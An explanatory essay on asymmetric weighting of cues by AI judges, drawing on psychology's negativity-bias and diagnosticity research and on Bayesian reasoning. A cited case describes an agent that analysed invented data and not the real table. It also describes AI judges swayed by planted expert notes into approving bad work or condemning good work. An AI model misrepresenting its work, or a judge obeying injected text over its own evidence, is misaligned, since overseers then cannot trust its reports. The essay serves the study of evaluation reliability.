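# Do AI judges weigh bad signals more than good ones?

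## AI judges, the cues that reach them, and what asymmetry means

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or passes a verdict on a piece of work, usually one produced by another AI system. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to a prompt; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". It spread because the older methods of evaluation have drawbacks. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic metrics, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, are quick but cope badly with open questions that have many good answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a third option that can follow written grading instructions and quickly apply them to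 any number of answers.

An AI judge's prompt usually contains more than the work being judged. It may also include a label naming the author, a remark from an earlier reader, or the judge's own verdicts on the previous ten items. Each of these is a cue, meaning information that suggests the work is good or bad but isn't part of its quality. If unfavourable cues move verdicts further than equally strong favourable ones, AI judges have something like the negativity bias that psychologists describe in people, and anyone who relies on the verdicts needs to know whether the errors tend to be too harsh or too lenient.

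### Where AI judges work, and in what form

Developers use AI judges to score models on benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing them. They also use judges' verdicts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. When an AI judge gives the scores, the model learns the judge's consistent errors. Developers also use judges to filter the machine-written text that later models train on.

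A growing share of the work that AI judges review comes from agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Other judges check an agent's actions for safety while it is still working. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have a separate reviewer agent approve or deny the main agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. The reviewer gives a reason with each decision, according to OpenAI's documentation. On most plans, Anthropic's rival product Claude Code has defaulted since August 2026 to an automated check that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

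These judges give different kinds of verdicts. A scoring judge gives a single piece of work a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the model's reasoning written before the score. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. Many judges in agent work answer yes or no to questions such as whether the agent finished the task or whether a command may run.

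The form of the verdict affects how easily a cue can sway a judge and how easily an experimenter can detect the effect. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer, and they consider pairwise comparison less vulnerable. A yes/no verdict hides any shift that doesn't cross the threshold. A cue might move a judge from near certainty to serious doubt without changing its "yes", whereas a ten-point scale would show a drop.

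The term "agentic judge" describes how a judge gets its evidence. An ordinary judge has only the text in its prompt, while an agentic judge has tools and can check the work itself, for example by running code or querying a database. It may then report its finding as a score or as a yes or no. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard reason for wanting one. An agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the transcript sees the announcement but can't check the database. Being able to check turns out to protect a judge from stray remarks less than one might expect.

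### Three routes into the prompt

Ye and colleagues split a judge's prompt into the system instruction *I*, the question *Q* and the response *R*. A system instruction is the standing text, normally from the developer, that tells the model its job. To test for bias, they alter *I* or *R* without affecting the response's correctness, run the judge again, and count it as biased if its verdict changes. Every experiment on cues needs a baseline verdict, which is the judge's verdict on the unaltered prompt.

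Cues reach the judge by three routes, and this notation covers two of them. The first is through the response, with the cue attached to the answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer to make it seem to come from a stronger or weaker model, or added a line such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful". For these labels, they left the body of the answer unchanged, so a change in score can only come from the label or from chance.

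A cue can also be a note or score from an earlier reviewer, typically placed in the instruction or in a message beside the work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) lists the ordinary ways this happens: a human reviewer leaves a comment, a cheaper model attaches a triage label on a first pass, or the grading rubric's writer mentions a particular failure they expected. Most of these notes are well meant, and many are correct.

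The last route by which cues reach the judge is the conversation itself. Sending many items through one conversation costs less than opening a new one for each, but it keeps the judge's earlier verdicts in view. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asks whether a code reviewer that has just rejected ten submissions judges the eleventh fairly. These earlier verdicts are the oddest of the cues, because nobody has said anything about the eleventh submission. A run of rejections is evidence about one item only to the extent that neighbouring items tend to be alike.

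The routes describe where a cue appears, so the same content can reach a judge by more than one route. For example, Xu and colleagues attach a majority's opinion to the answer, while Ye and colleagues put a similar opinion ("90% believe that R1 is better") in the instruction.

### A migration and a false note

Brown and colleagues describe a case in which a cue influenced an agentic judge. An agent was asked to move 200 customer records into an existing database table, and did so correctly. A judge with access to the database counted the new rows, looked at the range of ID numbers, confirmed that certain fields held the required values and compared individual records with the originals. It concluded with 0.99 confidence that the agent had succeeded.

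The experimenters then ran the same judge on the same migration with a false note added to the prompt. According to the note, a domain expert had independently reviewed the run and verified that the agent definitely did not succeed. The judge queried the database again and still found all 200 rows. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated a successful migration, but it returned a verdict of no, at 0.70, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

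A note saying that this migration had succeeded could have raised the verdict very little, because the baseline was already a yes at 0.99. Seeing the effect of a favourable note requires a run that failed, and Brown and colleagues also have one. The agent was asked to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but it built its own tables of 12 invented rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note from an expert vouching that the agent had met every requirement, the judge looked no further than the 12-row tables and gave the work 95.

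Any judge can condemn good work (a false alarm), as happened with the migration, or approve bad work (a miss), as happened with the invented employees. These two cases are not evidence of which error is easier to induce, because the researchers picked both to show what can go wrong, and because one verdict is a yes or no and the other is a score.

Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the job. OpenAI accepted a few more misses from its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. For a safety check, misses are the greater danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89%, missing 116. Because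 every planted command was dangerous, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### Measuring the asymmetry

Asymmetry, in what follows, is a difference in how far matched favourable and unfavourable cues move the verdict. Suppose a scoring judge gives an answer 6 out of 10 with no cue, 4 with an unfavourable label and 6.5 with the favourable counterpart. The bad label moved the score by 2 points and the good one by 0.5, so the asymmetry is 1.5 points towards bad news. In general, with *b* for the baseline score, *u* for the score under the unfavourable cue and *f* for the score under the favourable one:

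asymmetry = (*b* − *u*) − (*f* − *b*)

A positive result means that the unfavourable cue changed the score more than the favourable cue did. For a yes/no judge, one can replace the score with the share of "yes" verdicts over repeated runs, and for a pairwise judge, with the share of comparisons that the answer wins.

The interpretation of an asymmetry depends on how closely the good and bad cues are matched. Xu and colleagues pair "92% of reviewers found this helpful" with "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", which makes the unfavourable label slightly milder. Brown and colleagues keep the expert and the confident tone the same and change only whether the agent met all of the requirements or left some unmet, but "some unmet" is a weaker claim about the work than "all met". Even notes with perfectly parallel wording may differ in evidential strength (their likelihood ratio) if reviewers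 praise freely and complain only with cause. An asymmetry in the verdicts therefore describes how the judge behaves but doesn't establish whether the judge is making a mistake.

Experimenters report the size of a shift in several units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points, although it is a relative increase of 50%. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, which lets readers compare experiments that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Temkit reports one result both ways. Earlier verdicts in the conversation shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, with a *d* of 0.17 in size. If that *d* is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, the individual shifts had a spread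 of roughly 32 points, so some items could have shifted far more than the average.

Brown and colleagues use the harmful flip rate, the share of correct baseline verdicts that a cue turns into wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, their main judge, was right without a cue on 57 of the database tasks, and the false note overturned 15 of those verdicts, or 26%. They avoid the problem of headroom by using each cue only where it can cause an error. Failure notes go to good runs that the judge had passed, and success notes go to bad runs that it had failed. But this means the two directions are measured on different runs, and the good runs may simply have been more open to dispute than the bad ones.

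Each of these figures should be compared with how often verdicts change by chance, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran judges on identical input at a setting that allows some randomness, and between 6% and 9% of the verdicts changed without any cue. This is why Brown and colleagues judge each item three times with the cue and three times without, and take the majority verdict in each case.

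### Leniency is a different property

A judge can approve too much and still react more strongly to bad signals than to good ones. Leniency is a judge's overall tendency to approve, whatever the cues, and researchers measure it by counting errors against known answers. Sun and colleagues did this for 27 models that judged recordings of agents working on computers and phones. Human annotators had determined which of the 1,019 runs succeeded. Each judge received a score for success recall, the share of successful runs it accepted, and for fail recall, the share of failed runs it caught. GPT-4o was lenient, accepting 96.8% of the successes but catching only 69.0% of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 was stricter, accepting 80.9% of the successes and catching 87.2% of the failures. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

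None of this shows how the same judges would respond to a planted note. GPT-4o approves about 97 of 100 good runs and 31 of 100 bad ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that for a judge with this record, a note reporting failure cuts approvals of good runs to 67, while a note reporting success raises approvals of bad runs to 41. Without a note, the judge wrongly approves 31 bad runs and wrongly rejects 3 good ones, so it is too lenient. Yet the unfavourable note moves its approvals by 30 percentage points and the favourable one by 10. A strict judge could show the reverse, rejecting most work but approving it whenever someone vouches for it.

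Leniency and asymmetry also need different remedies. A developer can offset leniency by raising the score required for approval, for example from 7 to 8. This doesn't change how strongly the cues affect scores, and it may allow a single bad remark to push more good work below the threshold.

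## Why people give more weight to bad information

Most of the evidence that people give more weight to bad information comes from research on impression formation, the study of how people form opinions of one another. In a 1946 study by Solomon Asch, participants heard a short list of traits describing a stranger. Asch changed one trait from group to group to see how the overall impression shifted. When later researchers following his approach mixed good traits with bad ones, the bad ones usually affected the impression more.

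Researchers still disagree about the reason. Some think people have a general negativity bias, which leads them to give bad information extra weight in almost every area of life simply because it is bad. Others think people weigh information by its diagnosticity, meaning how well it distinguishes one kind of person from another, and that bad behaviour happens to be more diagnostic in the cases psychologists studied first.

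### The early findings

*Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) describes an explanation that David Kanouse and Reid Hanson offered in 1972, which contains a little of both ideas. Most of what happens to people is good, so they come to treat good as normal, and a bad event is then further from normal than a good one. Kanouse and Hanson also noticed that a bad feature does most of its damage when nobody can separate it from the good ones. A rancid taste, for example, ruins a whole soup, however good the other ingredients. They even suggested that people overweight the bad only in mixtures of this kind.

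In *Attention and weight in person perception* (1980), Susan Fiske had undergraduates rate how likeable they found 16 people, each shown in two photographs, one of behaviour related to sociability and one of behaviour related to civic activism. The behaviours ranged from very good to very bad. Participants operated the slide changer themselves, so Fiske could measure attention by how long they spent on each photograph. They looked longer at negative behaviour and gave it more weight in their ratings. They did the same with extreme behaviour, including extremely good behaviour, which suggests that badness alone doesn't explain the effect. Fiske proposed that people attend to whatever is informative, and that a cue is informative when it sets someone apart from most other people.

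### Four forms of negativity bias

By 2001 the term covered so many findings that Rozin and Royzman sorted them into four forms.

Negative potency means that a bad event has a stronger effect than a good event of the same objective size. To show this, experimenters need to measure both events on the same scale, usually money. The best-known case is the endowment effect: people who have just been given an object at random want about twice as much to give it up as other people would pay to get it. But losses don't always outweigh gains. Rozin and Royzman consider the endowment effect perhaps the most robust case, and report that in their own unpublished data, simply losing money didn't reliably have a stronger effect than winning it.

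Steeper negative gradients mean that, as things get closer, bad things get worse faster than good things get better. The main evidence is a 1948 experiment in which Brown measured how hard rats in an alley pulled towards food or away from the site of an electric shock. Both pulls got stronger as the rat got closer, but the pull away from the shock rose more steeply.

Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad things is worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. The difference between the two sums reflects potency. If the same person would still be unhappy to have both happen on one day, that shows dominance, because the loss and the win should cancel out. Rozin and Royzman give the example that a cockroach's brief contact with a meal makes the meal inedible, but adding good food to a plate of cockroaches doesn't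 make them appetising.

Negative differentiation means people have a more detailed picture of the bad than of the good. Rozin and Royzman listed 31 English words for the quality of pain but could find only 14 for pleasure.

Potency and dominance are the two forms that matter most to reviewers, because they rarely see only good or only bad information. Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis reported in 2000 that the bias disappeared when they compared impressions of wholly good and wholly bad people. Rozin and Royzman take this to mean that the bias in impressions reflects dominance, as Kanouse and Hanson had suspected.

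### What a theft rules out

Diagnosticity theory starts from what people expect of one another. In 1979 Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that everyone assumes each trait goes with a certain range of behaviour, and that these ranges are asymmetric. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the theory in detail.

People assume that a very honest person hardly ever steals, even when there is something to gain, but they don't assume that a thief hardly ever acts honestly. A thief pays for most of his shopping, tells the truth about most things, and has good reasons to look honest. Observers therefore learn very little from an honest act, because they would expect it from either kind of person. They would expect a theft only from a dishonest person, so a single theft can be enough for them to judge someone dishonest.

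With ability, the ranges are reversed. A good pianist can play badly when tired or bored, or on purpose, but a beginner can't play a difficult sonata well, however hard he tries. A good performance therefore rules out the beginner, but either of them could give a poor one.

Reeder and his colleagues later checked whether people hold these assumptions. Participants thought that, if offered a reward, a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. They also thought that a very intelligent person could pass for a very unintelligent one, but that the reverse was unlikely.

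John Skowronski and Donal Carlston turned this into a general theory of cues in 1987. In their theory, a cue usually makes one category more probable and another less, without ruling either out, and the bigger the difference, the more weight people give the cue. To measure the difference, they asked participants how likely people with opposite traits were to do the same thing. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes one pair of questions, which asked how likely an honest person and a dishonest person were to take cash out of a roommate's wallet. Participants used a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely) to rate behaviours that ranged from extremely honest to extremely dishonest, and a similar set about intelligence and stupidity.

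The answers showed the reversal that the theory predicts, with bad behaviour more diagnostic of morality and good behaviour more diagnostic of ability. Skowronski and Carlston reviewed the competing explanations in 1989 and favoured diagnosticity. In 1992 they showed that the same reversal appears when people form impressions from mixed evidence. Dishonest acts outweighed honest ones, but intelligent acts outweighed stupid ones. Participants still considered a person intelligent after one highly intelligent act and three stupid ones.

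Three bad performances did not outweigh one good one, even though they were still negative information. This result is the hardest to explain with a general negativity bias.

One difficulty with the theory is that most of the early experiments used extreme traits or behaviour, or didn't report moderate behaviour separately. Rusconi and colleagues ran four studies on moderate behaviour. In one, 48 Italian students estimated the probability that a person with a given trait would act against it. They thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly, the opposite of what Reeder and Brewer's account implies for thieves and honest people. Across all four studies, with 409 participants in total, the effect had a *d* of 0.43 for both moral traits and competence traits.

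If people assume that fair colleagues are sometimes unfair, they shouldn't infer much from a small unfair act. Wojciszke and colleagues had already found something close to this in 1993, when they had participants read about a man called Paul. Paul's bad acts carried more weight than his good ones when the bad acts included causing an accident and running away, and the good acts included returning surplus change. The negativity effect disappeared when he had only pushed to the front of a queue and, on the good side, admitted to an examiner that he didn't know an answer. Diagnosticity theory can explain these results if people have different expectations about small and large misdeeds. But then we can't predict from the domain alone whether good or bad information will carry more weight.

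Rusconi and colleagues suggest that people make the assumptions found in their study because it is safer to expect that a decent person may let you down than to rely on a bad person behaving well. If so, the assumptions that diagnosticity theory depends on may themselves come from a fear of bad outcomes, and the two theories are harder to distinguish than their supporters suggest.

### Rare things, similar things and bad reviews

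The theory so far doesn't explain where people get their beliefs about who does what. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013) argue that people give more weight to behaviour they believe to be rare, and that this principle alone explains both halves of the reversal. Gross dishonesty and great skill are both rare. In experiments in this line of work, participants read in sequence about several acts by the same person, and the later acts give a different impression from the earlier ones. In an example from Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), Laura translates a menu for a foreigner and gives money to charity, then heckles a woman speaking about human rights. The experiments test how much the last act changes the opinion participants formed from the earlier ones.

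Rarity and diagnosticity often occur together, but they are different. Few people own a harp, yet owning one isn't evidence of honesty or dishonesty, because honest and dishonest people are about equally likely to have one. Something rare is diagnostic only if it is noticeably more common among one kind of person. So the finding of Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues supports diagnosticity theory without proving that people make the comparison the theory describes, since they may simply react to what is unusual.

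Rozin and Royzman doubt that rarity or diagnosticity alone can explain moral judgement. They point out that heroic acts must be about as rare and as diagnostic as murders, but one heroic act doesn't cancel a murder. They asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, on separate occasions and at the risk of his own life each time, to be forgiven for killing one person. The median answer was 25. But the question was about forgiveness, and diagnosticity theory is about what people infer, so it explains little about what they will forgive. Someone might be quite sure that a man who has rescued ten strangers is now a good person and still think that he hasn't made up for the killing.

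Christian Unkelbach, Hans Alves and Alex Koch argue that the cause lies in the world people learn from, where good information is more frequent than bad and good things are more alike than bad things. A comfortable room lies within a narrow band of temperatures, whereas an uncomfortable one can be too hot or too cold. Many other qualities also have one acceptable range, between too little and too much. On their account, bad information stands out because it is rarer and more varied. The same differences can explain some advantages of good information, for instance that people are quicker to recognise positive words as positive. Consistent with the claim about frequency, Boucher and Osgood found in a 1969 comparison of 13 languages that people use positive words more often than negative ones.

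Similarity can give readers a reason, apart from rarity, to weigh bad reports more heavily. If good things resemble one another, a tenth favourable report mostly repeats the other nine, while a tenth unfavourable report may well mention a new fault. This reason would hold even if readers had no particular fear of bad products.

Paul Herr, Frank Kardes and John Kim applied the idea of diagnosticity to products in 1991. They found that an in-person word-of-mouth recommendation strongly affected what people thought of a product, but the effect shrank or vanished when participants also had extremely negative information about the product's features. Their reasoning resembles the argument about thieves. Good, average and poor products all have some good features, so a good feature doesn't show which kind a product is, whereas a very bad feature points clearly to a poor one. In more recent research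 on online reviews, readers also tend to find negative reviews more helpful. *Impact of online negative and positive reviews on app innovation*, a 2025 paper, collects such findings and adds that negative reviews take more thought to write, which, if true, would explain part of their extra weight.

Professional reviewers show the asymmetry too. The two experiments in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* are perhaps the closest human counterpart to an AI judge that sees an earlier reviewer's score. Expert evaluators scored research proposals, then saw other experts' scores and could revise their own. They changed their scores more when the others' scores were lower than when they were higher by a similar amount. Their written comments suggest why. Evaluators who saw lower scores looked for further weaknesses in the proposal, while those who saw neutral or higher scores were more likely to feel confirmed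 in their first opinion and checked less.

This is called negativity bias in the experiments, but it fits diagnosticity theory equally well. A colleague's low score may mean that they spotted a flaw, while a high score may mean only that they missed it. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often experts' low scores and high scores turn out to be right.

### Negative evidence and weaker evidence

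A cue can lower someone's opinion either by being bad news itself or by weakening existing good news. Khadpe and colleagues separate these possibilities in a study of messages labeled "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Earlier experiments had found that people think less warmly of someone who sends an AI-assisted greeting or apology. They may take the AI's help as a sign of coldness, or they may just see an assisted apology as weaker evidence of warmth.

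Putting the same label on an unpleasant message would test which explanation is right. If the label is a sign of coldness, it should make a boastful or accusing sender look even colder. If it weakens whatever the message conveys, an accusing sender should look no colder than without it, and maybe a little warmer.

In the first study, 119 participants read a message from a friend called John, who either apologised for his part in a badly received event or blamed the reader for it. They said how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. Khadpe and colleagues converted the two answers into a score from 0 (only a cold person would write this way) to 1 (only a warm person would), with 0.5 meaning that both were equally likely to. The label lowered the apology's score from 0.75 to 0.50 and raised the accusation's from 0.39 to 0.50, so on average neither labelled message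 indicated whether John was warm or cold. The change for the accusation was not statistically significant when tested separately.

A second study, with 280 participants, added thanks and boasts and asked how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
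| Accusation | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Ratings clearly dropped for thanks and apologies, but the small rises for boasts and accusations could easily be chance. The results still count against the idea that the label simply makes a person seem less warm, because the ratings of 4.08 for the unpleasant messages had plenty of room to fall and didn't. They give weaker support to the claim that the label softens bad impressions. The unpleasant messages had left John almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so there was hardly any coldness to soften.

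When participants were asked why John had used AI, most said that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons they gave concerned his character. But people who saw the AI label rated his competence lower on average (4.09 against 4.70), and this drop didn't depend reliably on the type of message. The same label can therefore weaken the evidence about one quality and be negative evidence about another. An experimenter who attached the label only to friendly messages, and asked only for an overall opinion, would see a negative effect but couldn't tell which kind it was.

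### Objections to a general bias

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) made the boldest case for a general negativity bias in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a review whose title became the slogan for the idea. They wrote that the greater power of bad events may be a general law of psychology. Many researchers still treat negativity bias as settled. For example, *Negative emotions concentrate while positive emotions diffuse in football fan rivalries* (2026) calls it one of the most robust findings in psychology.

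The philosopher Jennifer Corns thinks the claim is too vague to test. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), she argues that the review uses conflicting measures of strength. In different places, the review counts both slower and faster processing of bad information as evidence. By that standard, almost any difference between good and bad will confirm the theory.

Corns's other main complaint is that the theory says bad things outweigh equally good ones, so someone first has to establish that the two were equal. If the bad one has the larger effect, a critic can always say that it was the bigger event. For example, losing a job and receiving a compliment aren't equal, and it is hard to say what compliment would be equal to losing a job.

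Corns also offers other explanations for the evidence. One, as in diagnosticity theory, is that people may give bad information more weight when it is more informative. Here Corns follows Kellermann, who had suggested much earlier that the negativity effect in first impressions should be called an "informativeness effect", since a good trait such as brilliance can outweigh a bad one such as clumsiness. Another is that an insult from a partner may have more effect than a hug because people expect hugs from a partner, not insults. Finally, some events, such as injury and death, matter enormously.

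Defenders have replies to much of this. Baumeister and colleagues accepted that information might explain first impressions, but thought it couldn't account for the same pattern in so many other areas. Corns answers that information and expectation apply well beyond first impressions. On the problem of equality, Rozin and Royzman have a better defence than Corns acknowledges. To demonstrate dominance, an experimenter asks people to rate the good thing and the bad thing separately and then together. Whatever made the bad thing seem bigger is already in its own rating, so if the combination is still rated worse than the sum of the two, the size of the bad event can't be the reason. However, some of the purest evidence of this sort was unpublished when they wrote, including a study in which people rated a sweater worn by both a liked and a disliked person.

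There is also evidence that bad words draw more attention than good ones when both are about equally informative. In 1991 Pratto and John asked people to name the colour a word appeared in and ignore its meaning. People were slower when the word named an undesirable trait than when it named a desirable one, even when Pratto and John balanced the words for extremity and controlled for how common the traits were. Diagnosticity theory doesn't obviously explain this result. But being distracted by a word isn't the same as giving it more weight in a judgement.

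Other findings suggest that the negativity bias isn't universal. Rozin and Royzman concede that memory seems to favour the good, at least after some time has passed. *Implicit Negativity Bias Leads to Greater Loss Aversion and Learning during Decision-Making* cites a review by Kauschke and colleagues, which concluded that the bias doesn't always arise and that people sometimes show a positive bias instead.

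Researchers also disagree about whether bad impressions last. Rothbart and Park found in 1986 that people think good reputations are hard to gain and easy to lose, while bad ones are easy to gain and hard to lose. But Siegel (2018) reports that people are less certain of their beliefs about bad individuals than of their beliefs about good ones, and so revise them more readily. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, suggests how both could be true. People avoid those who have made a bad impression, and so never have the experiences that might correct it. A falsely good impression leads to more contact, which corrects it. Unless circumstances keep people in contact, bad opinions will therefore last longer than good ones even if people weigh every experience evenly, so an apparent negativity bias may have nothing to do with weighting.

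### Where the two theories make different predictions

Both theories predict that a theft will outweigh a kindness, so repeating that experiment with other thefts and kindnesses won't show which is right. A test needs cases where the bad behavior isn't more informative than the good behavior.

The simplest way to distinguish diagnosticity from a general negativity bias is to have people judge ability instead of morality. Skowronski and Carlston found that successes then count for more than failures, which favours diagnosticity. There could still be a general negativity bias, but only a modest one that makes a failure count for slightly more than its information warrants, though still less than a success.

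A more direct test would vary how common bad things are. Visitors to a town might learn that nearly all its restaurants are poor and that even the good ones often have bad nights. According to diagnosticity theory, these visitors should give a bad meal little weight and an excellent meal a lot. If people give bad information extra weight simply because it is bad, the visitors should still give the bad meal more weight than this knowledge justifies.

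The theories also disagree about good and bad cues that are equally diagnostic. An experimenter could ask one group of people how likely honest and dishonest people are to do various things, then pick pairs of acts in which the good act is as strong evidence of honesty as the bad act is of dishonesty. A second group would then form impressions from these acts. Diagnosticity theory predicts equal shifts in opposite directions, while a negativity bias predicts a larger shift for the bad act. The test depends on matching the acts accurately according to the participants' own beliefs, since people can weigh a cue sensibly given what they believe about honest and dishonest people, even if those beliefs are wrong.

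Finally, the two theories differ on whether the stakes matter. Rozin and Royzman trace negativity bias partly to evolution, because an animal that misses a meal can find another, but one that fails to notice a predator may die. On that view, bad information should carry more weight when mistakes are more dangerous. Diagnosticity theory doesn't predict this for beliefs. Someone choosing a babysitter might reasonably reject a candidate on weaker evidence than someone choosing a gardener would, but the same rumour of dishonesty should make both equally suspicious.

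## When unequal weighting is correct, and how to measure it

An AI judge that reacts more to complaints than to praise may be biased, or complaints may be stronger evidence than praise. To tell which, we can compare how far each cue moves the judge's verdict with how far it should under Bayes' rule.

### How far a cue should move a judge

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, relates a belief before a piece of evidence to the belief after it. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If some work has a 75% chance of being bad, the odds of "bad" are 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the odds form of the rule, which for a judge and a cue becomes:

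odds of "bad" after the cue = odds of "bad" before the cue × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of bad work that gets the cue ÷ share of good work that gets it

The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a cue is. A ratio of 1 means that the cue appears equally often with good and bad work, so it should not affect the judgment, however alarming it sounds.

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of bad work and 5% of good work. A flag then multiplies the odds that the work is bad by 60/5, or 12. The reviewer leaves 95% of good work and 40% of bad work unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that the work is good by 95/40, or about 2.4. Starting from even odds, a judge should be 92% sure that flagged work is bad, but only 70% sure that unflagged work is good. Even a judge with no negativity bias should therefore respond much more strongly to a flag than to its absence.

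On a hard test, a pass can be stronger evidence than a fail. If 40% of strong systems pass and only 2% of weak ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is strong by 20, while a fail multiplies the odds that it is weak by 98/60, or about 1.6. A judge that starts at even odds should be 95% sure the system is strong after a pass, but only 62% sure it is weak after a fail.

In both examples the rarer cue has the larger effect. This must happen when there are only two possible cues, because a judge's belief beforehand must equal the average of its possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how often each cue occurs. Starting from even odds, the judge sees a flag 32.5% of the time and moves 42 percentage points towards "bad". It sees no flag 67.5% of the time and moves 20 points towards "good". Multiplying each shift by its frequency gives the same result. So if complaints carry any information,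 a complaint should move a judge further than silence does where reviewers seldom complain, and silence should move it further where they complain about nearly everything.

Even when a flag has a large likelihood ratio, the verdict should also depend on how common bad work is. If 10% of the work is bad, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises the odds of "bad" from 1:9 to 12:9, a 57% chance. A judge that rejected all flagged work would be wrong about 43% of it.

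The ratio also has to account for the evidence the judge already has. For the agentic judge that counted 200 migrated rows, the ratio should compare how often an expert would report failure on bad runs and on good runs, considering only runs where all the rows are present. The expert's note could still be useful if the expert might have noticed something outside the database, but it adds very little if the expert could only have checked the same rows.

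Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this log-odds scale for thinking about the strength of evidence. With natural logarithms, even odds are 0, a probability of 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. The reviewer's flag moves the log-odds 2.5 units towards "bad" and silence moves them 0.9 towards "good", so three silent reviewers roughly cancel one who raises a flag, provided all four work independently.

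The log-odds scale also lets us define negativity bias exactly. The weight of a cue is the shift it causes in the judge's log-odds, divided by the shift that its likelihood ratio warrants. A judge with a weight of 1 for every cue uses the evidence correctly, even if its verdicts look lopsided. A judge with a negativity bias has a larger weight for unfavourable cues than for favourable ones. If a judge goes from even odds to 97% "bad" after the flag, its log-odds have shifted by 3.5 when the flag warrants 2.5, so its weight for the flag is 1.4. If it goes from even odds to 70% "good" after silence, its weight for silence is 1.

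A judge can be biased even when some of its asymmetry is justified. In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, limited and asymmetric evidence led even an ideal observer to make lopsided choices, and human participants exaggerated the imbalance.

### Costs belong in the threshold

People often defend extra weight on bad news by pointing out that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a judge thinks that some work is bad with probability *p*. If it condemns the work it risks a false alarm, and if it approves the work it risks a miss. Condemning has the lower expected cost when:

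*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

A judge should condemn an item when the odds that it is bad exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is a 50% chance of being bad. If a miss is nine times as harmful, as it might be for a check on dangerous commands, the judge should stop anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the judge should condemn only when that chance is above 80%.

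None of these consequences affects the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, flagged work has a 92% chance of being bad, whether it is a poem or a command that deletes a database.

Making a judge cautious by having it count every flag double fails for bad work that nobody has flagged. Suppose 30% of submissions are bad, but one that the reviewer hasn't flagged has only a 15% chance of being bad. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the judge should stop any submission with more than a 10% chance of being bad, including this one. A judge that counts flags double but keeps a 50% threshold will let it through, because there is no flag to double. If someone later applies a cautious threshold to this judge's probabilities, the harm of a miss will count twice for flagged work.

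Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, a model of how observers decide whether a faint signal is present. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer sets a criterion, which is how much evidence is enough for a "yes", and can move it when the payoffs change. Sensitivity is a different quantity, which measures how well the evidence separates signal from noise. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* gives the example of a stick and a snake. Mistaking a stick for a snake is mostly harmless, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. It therefore makes sense for a walker to jump at sticks, even without believing that most of them are snakes.

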